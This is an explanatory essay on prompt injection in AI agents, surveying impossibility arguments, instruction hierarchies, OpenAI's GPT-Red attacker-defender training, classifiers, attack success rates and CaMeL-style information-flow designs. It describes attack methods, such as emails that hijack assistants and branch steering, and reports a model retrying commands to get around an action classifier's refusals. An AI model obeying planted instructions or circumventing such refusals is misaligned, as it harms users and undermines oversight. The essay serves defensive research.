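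David C therefore suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could propose a repair for Tymshare's compiler because its programmers knew on whose behalf it wrote to each file. No programmer wrote equivalent code for a language model, which has only learned tendencies. In David C's view, detecting injections, marking data and training models to favour real instructions all "overlay" a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks it.

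### The argument, premise by premise

The full argument, from the way models work to the vulnerability of agents, has four premises:

1. Only a mechanism that prevents data from acting as instructions can eliminate injection.
2. Language models have no such mechanism.
3. Neither a boundary that a model learns nor a filter around it can be a fully dependable substitute.
4. If an attacker can deceive the model, the attacker can hijack the agent.

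David C argues for premises 1 to 3, which concern models. Premise 4 extends the conclusion to agents, and David C's advice assumes that good design can at least partly prevent a model's weakness from carrying over to the agent.

Eliminating a vulnerability requires a complete fix, but engineers have contained other vulnerabilities without one. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) compare the weakness in language models to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data from its memory as code. Engineers contained buffer overflows over about three decades with a series of measures. Attackers found ways around several of them, but together the measures made attacks much harder. We can therefore infer from the lack of a complete fix that some risk will remain, but little about how much.

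Standard language models have no mechanism that separates instructions from data, but researchers have tried changing the design. *ASIDE* (2025) gives each token a different internal representation depending on whether it is part of the instructions or the data. An attacker can't forge this label by typing a marker. But text labelled as data still enters the calculation that determines the model's next action, and the model has to learn to treat it differently. Unlike a database, which cannot run a parameter as a command, a model with labelled tokens may still follow an instruction in the data.

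Labelling also assumes that someone knows in advance which text should count as instructions. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a document, the agent has to act on text that a stranger wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a policy here must find the new instructions in the data and then decide whether to follow them. It describes separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as a key research problem.

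A model might learn a reliable boundary between instructions and data even if nothing enforces it. Nothing in next-token prediction separates French from English, yet models that know both rarely switch between them by accident. The comparison is imperfect because nobody is searching for the rare sentence that causes a switch, whereas attackers do search for text that makes a model treat data as instructions.

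*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) investigated how models internally represent who is speaking. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained simple classifiers to read the role from the model's internal state. They found that models do represent roles, but that writing style affects the same internal features as the markers and has more influence when the two conflict. A stranger's text can therefore register as the user's if it sounds like the user. This supports David C's view of current models, because the boundary they have learned depends heavily on writing style, which the attacker controls. It does not show whether better training could make the markers count for more.

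Models also differ greatly in how well they keep to a boundary, even though they all predict the next token. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the outsider in only 6 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.4 and 65 for GPT-5.2. When the user stated the limit explicitly, GPT-5.2 still contacted the outsider in 12 scenarios, and the other two models did so in none. The test included no attacks, so it doesn't measure resistance to injection, but it shows that next-token prediction does not determine the failure rate, so training may be able to reduce it.

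### What the impossibility proofs establish

Several researchers have tried to prove that no defence can be perfect. Their results concern different defences, and each result depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real agent.

Pant and colleagues ask whether a model could work out from its internal representations whether text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

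*e* = ½(1 − *d*)

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of representation, the measure that Fei and colleagues used for invoices. The error is zero only if the two kinds never overlap. Pant and colleagues add that a stranger can word or encode the same content in endless ways, while training covers a finite number. They conclude that no defence inside the model can guarantee that its decisions about tools, refusals and memory depend only on what the stranger's text means and not on how it is encoded.

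The theorem assumes that trusted and untrusted text go through the same calculation, that nothing unforgeable separates them, and that this calculation also determines which actions to authorise. It doesn't apply if separate software authorises the actions.

Even within those limits, the argument proves less than Pant and colleagues suggest. Good performance on a finite set of examples never guarantees good performance on all others, but that is true of anything learned from examples and does not show that a particular model fails. The property they study also differs from resistance to hijacking, since a model that obeyed every stranger's instructions, however they were encoded, would have it.

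The overlap between trusted and untrusted representations is also partly an assumption. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, Pant and colleagues measured a statistical distance between the two that rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 in an early layer, then fell to 0.76 in the last. They interpret this as partial separation that the model fails to maintain. But sets of representations that don't overlap at all can produce the same values, so the measurement can't confirm that the two overlap.

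Other proofs concern filters placed in front of a model. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter that rewrites prompts can't have all three of these properties: leaving safe prompts unchanged, making every output safe, and being continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose that prompts lie along a line and their risk rises steadily, reaching the safety threshold at a point *z*. The filter leaves every prompt below *z* unchanged. Because the filter is continuous, its output can't jump at *z*, so it leaves *z* unchanged too, although *z* is not below the threshold.

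A computer has checked the proof, so any doubt is about how well it applies to real defences. Letting through a prompt exactly at the threshold is not a serious failure, and Bhatt and colleagues can show that clearly unsafe prompts get through only by making a further assumption about how steeply the risk rises. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that simply blocks suspicious text, because such a filter isn't continuous. It also doesn't cover training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on its output or human review.

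*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that blocks harmful prompts can't protect every possible model if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to open. This is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to open it, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof constructs a model that opens these puzzles and obeys the requests inside. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model's behaviour may be contrived, and the result doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use.

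Their conclusion also only partly supports David C's side. They argue that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, so safety can't come entirely from outside the model. If so, developers have more reason to improve the model's own resistance, even if it will never be perfect.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies when perfect enforcement is possible. If a model can produce any string of text, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Some rules have no such algorithm, as in Shi and colleagues' proof about predicting whether an agent will stay within its permissions. But a monitor watching a program run can perfectly enforce a ban on particular actions if someone has specified the actions and the monitor can see and stop each one.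 Amer and colleagues, who cite the NCSC, add that their result does not set a minimum for a guard's average error, so a guard may still be accurate in ordinary use.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal. Suppose an email claims that a department head has approved a refund. If the agent has the same information whether the claim is genuine or forged, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both cases. It therefore pays a forged claim with probability *p* and refuses a genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

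This theorem doesn't depend on how language models work, so it would apply equally to a human clerk. Perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't help, because the forged email need not contain an instruction. But the theorem applies only when the agent can't distinguish the two cases. An agent that can check a trustworthy record of approvals can tell them apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but they don't prove that it exists in every deployment.

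The same study also tested two injection detectors on 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs that differed only in whether one clause claimed an authorisation the user had not given. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Such scores are to be expected because the detectors could see only the email, not what the user had authorised. Many deployed filters have the same limitation.

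### The comparison with people

Organisations function even though people also fall for false claims. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), also from OpenAI, develops the comparison with the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer sets rules and also uses ordinary software to cap refunds and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a human in the agent's position and building those.

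The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. Scale is one important difference. A con artist who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, whereas many companies may run copies of the same model, and an attacker can practise on it in private. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an automated attacker refine emails until the emails got an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send messages its user had not authorised. The best emails, sent unchanged to assistants running on other models, succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-5.4, 89% on GPT-5.2 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

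Human controls may therefore need adjusting for agents. A limit of £50 per refund keeps the loss small when a customer deceives one clerk. If the same message works on an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day, the attacker could take £50 in each, so the company also needs a limit on the total. The comparison with human staff still shows that a company can limit its losses without perfect resistance to deception, because the cap works whether or not the clerk or model detects the lie.

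OpenAI expects "a maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. This forecast is compatible with David C's view that some risk will remain.

### From a deceived model to a hijacked agent

A flaw inherent in the model need not be inherent in the agent, because the harness around the model decides which of its requests to carry out. A deceived model can't send an email if the harness gives it no way to send one. Schneier's statement that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks", quoted in *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), does not show that a secure system is impossible, even if it was true of the systems then in use.

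David C recommends designing a system as if an attacker could directly control the model's tools, and using deterministic safeguards to restrict what those tools can do. A simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista is that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, the email assistant would lose access to private files and the ability to send messages as soon as it opened a stranger's email, since the stranger has neither.

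The rule would stop the theft, but it would also keep the assistant from doing its job of finding and sending documents that clients request. A looser rule might allow replies to known clients, but then a client's hijacked account could request the wrong file. Designs that limit the damage a deceived model can do are most effective when the task doesn't require acting on a stranger's words. When it does, the designer has to give up some usefulness or accept some risk.

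### The NCSC's conclusion and later positions

David C concludes that developers should reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks. Marking outside content as data can make injection harder, but blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. Developers should also log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed calls may reveal it early. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

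By December 2025 the NCSC had grown more pessimistic. Malwarebytes noted that two years earlier the centre had suggested prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future. The NCSC has not reversed its position since. In May 2026 it and agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

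The centre encourages organisations to adopt agents responsibly, starting small, and sees the likeliest benefits in repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. DIGIT quotes a stricter condition from the guidance, that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. In August the centre issued interim advice on more autonomous agents, with formal guidance to follow. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that the centre called for oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing (running an agent in a confined environment). Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarised another of the centre's points as not relying on the model's built-in safety features.

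OpenAI has also become more explicit about the limits of prevention. In November 2025 it called robustness to these attacks a "hard, open problem", and in December it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). But it trusts the model more than the NCSC does. In March 2026 it said that most attempts it knew of to extract private information from ChatGPT conversations had failed because safety training led the agent to refuse.

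## The view that training can make hijacking rare

Developers who rely on training can accept most of David C's argument. Even if nothing inside a language model prevents data from acting as instructions, a developer may be able to train the model until it almost never follows a stranger's instructions. OpenAI has made the largest public investment in this approach, although its researchers still describe robustness as "far from solved".

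### Who outranks whom

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in the context. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists four levels, from highest to lowest: system messages, developer messages, user messages and tool responses. System and developer messages contain the standing instructions of the companies that run the model and build the product. The harness labels each piece of text with its level, and training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. An email that an assistant fetches is a tool response, so an instruction inside it ranks below everything the user has asked for.

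The model shouldn't always ignore lower levels, because most of what users ask for is compatible with the operator's rules. OpenAI researchers introduced the hierarchy in 2024 and used two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer the request as a whole. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

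In newer examples, ordinary software can do the grading. A high-ranking message sets a rule, such as never revealing a secret PIN, and a lower-ranking message has an empty slot for an attacker to fill. A program then checks whether the PIN appears in the output. Such examples are easy to produce in bulk, but the program can grade them wrongly. Wallace and colleagues describe a case in which the rule banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the user asked for a reply in Chinese. The grader would have counted an ordinary Chinese reply as a violation. Because of such ambiguities, no model can score 100% on some of their tests.

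Like ASIDE's labels, a hierarchy can't settle how far an agent should obey a document that the user has asked it to follow.

### Separating and marking the data

Academic researchers worked on a simpler version of the problem, with one trusted instruction and one block of untrusted data. In StruQ (2024), Sizhe Chen and colleagues separated the two with reserved markers and used ordinary software to delete any copies of the markers from the data. They then trained a model to answer only the trusted instruction, using examples in which some of the data contained a planted instruction.

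SecAlign, a follow-up from an overlapping team, trained the model on a pair of answers for each example, one that followed the trusted instruction and one that followed the planted instruction. Training raised the probability of the first answer relative to the second, so the model learned what to avoid as well as what to produce.

Marking changes the text instead of the model. In spotlighting, a 2024 method from Microsoft researchers, the harness puts delimiters around untrusted text, replaces every space in it with an unusual character, or encodes all of it, and tells the model that text in this form is data. An attacker who guesses a delimiter can forge the end of the data block, but a mark between all the words is much harder to escape. Even this mark is only a cue, and the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

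These methods mostly trained models on attacks that people had already thought of. According to Wallace and colleagues, models quickly overfit to the patterns in such limited data and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

A developer can get a larger supply of attacks by training a model to invent them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its browser agent. In July 2026, the company announced a much larger version, GPT-Red. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained it with roughly as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent products.

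The method is self-play, in which an attacking model and a set of defending models learn from the same contests. One round goes as follows:

1. The training software picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where outside text enters the task, usually a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address.
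3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, observes the result and revises the draft.
4. Automated checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender carries on from there.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models, making behaviour that earned a reward more likely.

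The attacker and defender receive different rewards for indirect injection. Let *a* be 1 if a valid attack reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let *t* be 1 if the defender completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. In simplified form, the attacker's reward is *a* and the defender's is (1 − *a*)*t*.

Without the *t*, a defender could get the maximum score by refusing to open any email or by abandoning the task whenever it read something odd. It would be very hard to hijack but useless. With the *t*, the defender earns nothing for giving up, so it has to use the facts on a web page while ignoring the instructions. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the resulting robustness did not reduce normal capabilities and that OpenAI also tested for unnecessary refusals.

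When the attacker and defenders train together, the attacker has to keep finding new kinds of attack, because each kind stops earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist it. In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders improved fastest, and ended up most robust, when the attacker was learning too. An attacker facing a single defender often settled on one narrow type of attack, while an attacker facing many learned to probe each for its particular weaknesses.

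OpenAI finished training GPT-Red and then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which was not one of the defenders in these contests. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had generated attacks for training several previous models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because it would be useful to criminals.

### What the GPT-Red results measure

In the most quoted result, OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, an older model, in scenarios rebuilt from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Some of that lead probably comes from practice, since GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would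 not.

In support of this view, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model of that generation, failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct injection benchmark as its best model from four months earlier. In a direct injection, as OpenAI uses the term, the user tries to override the instructions of the system or the developer, whereas in a hijacking the user is the victim. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol follows the instruction hierarchy more reliably, but it doesn't measure resistance to malicious instructions in a stranger's email.

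GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The indirect rate is about 75 times the direct rate, so the direct figure alone would badly understate the risk of hijacking.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which is part of the debate about inherent weakness, found that writing style can outweigh the markers that tell a model who is speaking. One of the direct benchmarks uses an attack discovered by GPT-Red that exploits this, in which the planted text imitates the defender's reasoning. GPT-5.1, which had hierarchy training but no self-play, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. So training can make style count for much less, at least for a type of attack the developer knows about.

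The evidence on unfamiliar attacks is mixed. When OpenAI reran the human attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, none of them worked, but their writers had aimed them at other models and had no chance to revise them. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They kept some datasets and the whole field of agentic coding out of its training and tested it on those too. Its resistance on these tests ended up between just over 50% and 89%. The researchers had picked many of these attacks for their strength, so ordinary attacks would succeed less often. Still, robustness to familiar attacks is clearly easier to train than general robustness.

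GPT-Red's training also covers only part of the threat. It may alter one tool response or a small set of files, and it has been trained less on images and long conversations. Attacks that plant a memory in one session for use in another fall outside this training.

### Classifiers that screen inputs and actions

Most developers add classifiers, separate models that judge whether something looks like an attack. An input classifier checks a web page or email before the main model receives it, and an action classifier checks a tool call before the harness runs it. OpenAI uses several such monitors, and one reason it gives is that it can update them quickly when a new attack appears, without waiting to retrain the main model.

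An input classifier can stop an attack early, but it often misses the same kinds of attack as the detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested. An action classifier can compare the proposed action with the user's request, so it may catch an email to an unknown address even if the text that prompted it looked harmless.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an action classifier called Auto-review, in which a second model examines certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, blocks those it considers unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of test runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and exploited gaps in a deliberately poor configuration in 0.3%. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal. The test involved no attacker, but it shows that an action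 classifier works better when the agent complies with its refusals.

False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose one email in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails. Out of a million emails, it would flag 99 attacks and 9,999 legitimate messages, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. Users would soon ignore the alarms or turn the classifier off.

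If 0.5% of attacks deceive the model and the classifier misses 10% of attacks, the combined failure rate is the product, 0.05%, only if the two fail independently, and they probably don't. The crude attacks that a classifier catches most easily are often ones the model would have ignored anyway, and subtle text that deceives the model may also get past a classifier built from a similar model.

### The rates that developers publish

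| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks on coding, tool use and computer use | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same Gray Swan attacks, safeguards on | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
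| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, safeguards off | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, safeguards off | 17.8% at the first attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, safeguards on | 57.1% within 200 attempts |

The GPT-6 Astra rates and the Gray Swan comparison come from OpenAI. Cross (2026) gives the GPT-6 Sol figure in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Digital Applied (2026) took the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 figures from Anthropic's system card, and VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures.

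Hijacking rates have fallen quickly on tests that stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra failed about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's indirect attacks, and Fable 5 failed about one-fifth as often as Opus 4.8 in coding. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

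The results also depend heavily on whose attacks the tester used. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems, built its benchmark from 1,810 attacks selected from those competitions. Against GPT-6 Astra, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts cannot exceed 15 times the average chance per attempt, so the average was at least 8.5% ÷ 15, or about 0.57%. That is nearly three times the 0.21% that OpenAI measured with attacks from its own automated attacker, the kind it also uses in training.

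The type of task can matter even more. Opus 4.6 never failed in the coding test, but when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A single figure for a model doesn't show this difference. A flagship model's low failure rate also doesn't carry over to a cheaper model in the same family. GPT-6 Sol failed nearly 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

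Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have since become the leading models. Hijacking rates differ so much between related models and between tasks that buyers shouldn't assume a new release has the same rate as its predecessor. They need results for that model on the kind of task they plan to use it for, with the number of attempts and the safeguards stated.

### Six thousand failed emails

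A public challenge in 2026 gave some support to this view. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an email assistant that held a secret and invited people to extract it by emailing the assistant. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reported that all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed.

The assistant ran on Opus 4.6. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failed attempts would make a success rate above 0.05% unlikely, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The same model failed more than a sixth of the time in Anthropic's computer-use test. Both results can be right, since the attackers, tools and tasks were different.

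Irarrázaval's assistant also had an easy rule to follow. Its instructions prohibited revealing credentials, running commands or sending data out in response to an email. No honest sender needed any of those things, so the model could refuse them all and still do its job. An assistant that sends clients documents on request has a harder task, because it has to grant some emailed requests and refuse others that look much the same.

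Willison found the outcome surprising and took it as a sign that the developers' training makes attacks much harder. He still wouldn't recommend deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail too.

### Low rates and repeated attempts

The main objection to relying on training is that attackers can try again. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. If 200 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

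1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the chance of a breach at 1% over 200 attempts, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Training has produced reductions of that size on some benchmarks, but cutting the rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would still leave a persistent attacker with nearly a one in ten chance of success over 200 attempts.

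Real attempts are not independent, however, which can help either side. If an agent resists an attack once, it will probably resist a near copy, so repeated attempts add less than the formula suggests. Suppose the average success rate is 0.5% because each attempt has a 5% chance in a tenth of scenarios and no chance in the rest. An attacker who makes 200 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario then has about a 10% chance of success, not 63%. The Opus 4.6 results show the same effect. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but none did in about a fifth of the computer-use scenarios.

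But attackers learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues had a model attack a defender and found that, with the same number of tries, it succeeded more often when it could revise each attack based on the last result than when it had to start afresh every time. An attacker who can choose among many targets can also look for the tenth that are vulnerable.

Detection changes the calculation because a failed attempt may give the attacker away. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that the defender notices a failed one and shuts the attacker out for good. To succeed at attempt *k*, the attacker must first fail *k* − 1 times without being noticed, which gives a probability of *p*[(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]^(*k* − 1). Adding this up over an unlimited number of attempts gives

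*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

When *p* is 0.5% and *d* is only 5%, the attacker's total chance of success is about 9%. It falls to about 5% if the defender notices one failure in ten. A strict limit of ten attempts does about as well, holding the chance to 4.9%. Modest detection can therefore help as much as a tenfold improvement in the model.

Both measures assume that the defender can recognise a returning attacker and see the attempts. A new email address may be enough to reset the count, and an attacker who sends one message to each of a thousand users never retries. Attackers can also rehearse on another model, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did, so a company's logs might show only the attempt that succeeded.

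## The view that system design can contain a deceived model

Training and classifiers reduce the chance that a stranger's text deceives the model. Many system designers assume that some text will eventually deceive it anyway. As David C recommends, they try to build the agent so that a deceived model can't do serious harm.

The designers disagree with the developers in the last section about what failure rate is acceptable. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a stricter standard. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger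 an action with harmful side effects. Ordinary software has to enforce this by refusing the action, whatever the model outputs. An engineer can then check that the system meets the standard by examining the software, without predicting how a model will respond to attacks that nobody has written yet.

### Labels, and a check before each action

Most of these designs borrow from information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. It labels each piece of data, updates the labels as a program combines the data, and checks them before the program does anything consequential.

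Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents. An integrity label lists everyone who could have written a value, and a confidentiality label lists everyone who may read it. If *W* is the set of possible writers and *R* the set of permitted readers, a value *z* made from *x* and *y* gets the labels

*W*(*z*) = *W*(*x*) ∪ *W*(*y*)

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

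Suppose the email assistant drafts a reply using a contract and a client's email. The user and Ben may read both, Ana may read only the contract, and the client may read only the email. Only the user and Ben may read the draft, since it could reveal something from either source. Anyone who wrote part of the contract or the email could have influenced the draft. Combined data is never more trustworthy or less secret than any of its sources.

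Nobody can reliably trace which parts of the context a model used to produce a particular output, so by default the output gets the combined label of everything in the context.

Before the harness runs a tool call, it compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call may go ahead only if no untrusted party could have influenced the choice of tool or its arguments.
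- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends information out may go ahead only if every recipient is already allowed to read that information.

The permitted-flow rule alone doesn't prevent hijacking. A stranger could still get the assistant to send the contract, but only to people who may read it anyway. The rule would also stop the assistant from sending the draft to the client, even if the user had asked it to. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore let a message go out if its recipients may read the contents or if only trusted text led to the call. In the second case, they assume that the user meant to share the contents.

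A simple version of this uses one label for the whole context. The rule that Willison and Bista discussed works like that, because it drops a model's privileges to the level of any party whose text the model processes. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to track individual values. But labels only become more restrictive, so an assistant that opens a newsletter could not send anything for the rest of the session, even if the newsletter was harmless.

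*Trident* (2026) uses an established name for this problem, "label creep", and explains why it is worse for agents than for ordinary programs. Once a program finishes a branch that depended on an untrusted value, that value stops affecting which steps come next. An agent chooses each step based on everything it has read so far, so untrusted text continues to influence every later step. The designs that follow differ mainly in how they keep untrusted text out of the context the agent uses to plan.

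### CaMeL and the caterer

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without seeing their contents.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers and others published in 2025, adds a program and a way to track where each value came from. Its name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". These capabilities are tags that record a value's source and who may read it, unlike Hardy's, which were tokens that carried permission to use a file.

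Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send the address in Bob's last message to a caterer, and gives the caterer's email address. A simplified CaMeL program for this would be:

```
message = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("Find the street address", message)
send_email(to="caterer@example.com", body=address)
```

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program. It has finished before anything fetches Bob's message.
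2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the message, tags it as coming from Bob's email, and shows none of it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter passes the message to the quarantined model and asks for the street address. The answer goes into `address`, which inherits the tags on `message`.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter looks up the policy for `send_email`. In Willison's account of a similar task, the policy is that the recipient must be trusted. Here the recipient comes from the user's own request, so the email goes out. If the recipient had come from Bob's message and the user had no record of it, the interpreter could have asked the user to approve the email.

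Suppose that Bob's message contains a hidden request for the user's contracts. The request may completely deceive the quarantined model, but that model can only return text and has no access to the contracts. The program has no line that searches for files. The planning model could have written one, but it never receives the message. At worst, the program sends the caterer an email with strange content.

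Separating the planning model from the quarantined model would not always be enough without tracking where data came from. In an example from the CaMeL paper that Willison discusses, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and both the document's name and Bob's email address are in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can alter what the quarantined model extracts from the notes can replace the address. The plan is still correct, but the document goes to the wrong person. CaMeL tags the substituted address as coming from the notes, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would catch it.

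The split can also keep the user's email private from the company that provides the planning model. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be a small one that runs on the user's own computer.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow paths in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The caterer program has a single path, so Bob's message can't add a step or change the order. If a program has branches, untrusted data can affect which one the interpreter takes, but it can't create a new one.

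Branches matter most for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for many things that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and identifies branch steering, an attack that leads the agent down a dangerous path its own plan allows, for example by placing a fake button on a page. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) responds by giving each branch its own list of permitted destinations and tools before the agent sees the screen. An attacker may still choose the branch, but can gain less from it.

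The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the data is true. If someone has taken over Bob's account, or Bob has copied the address from a fraudulent email, the caterer will deliver the food to the wrong place, even though every tag is correct and the agent did what the user asked. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A user who relied on that summary could miss something urgent, even though the agent took no unauthorised action.

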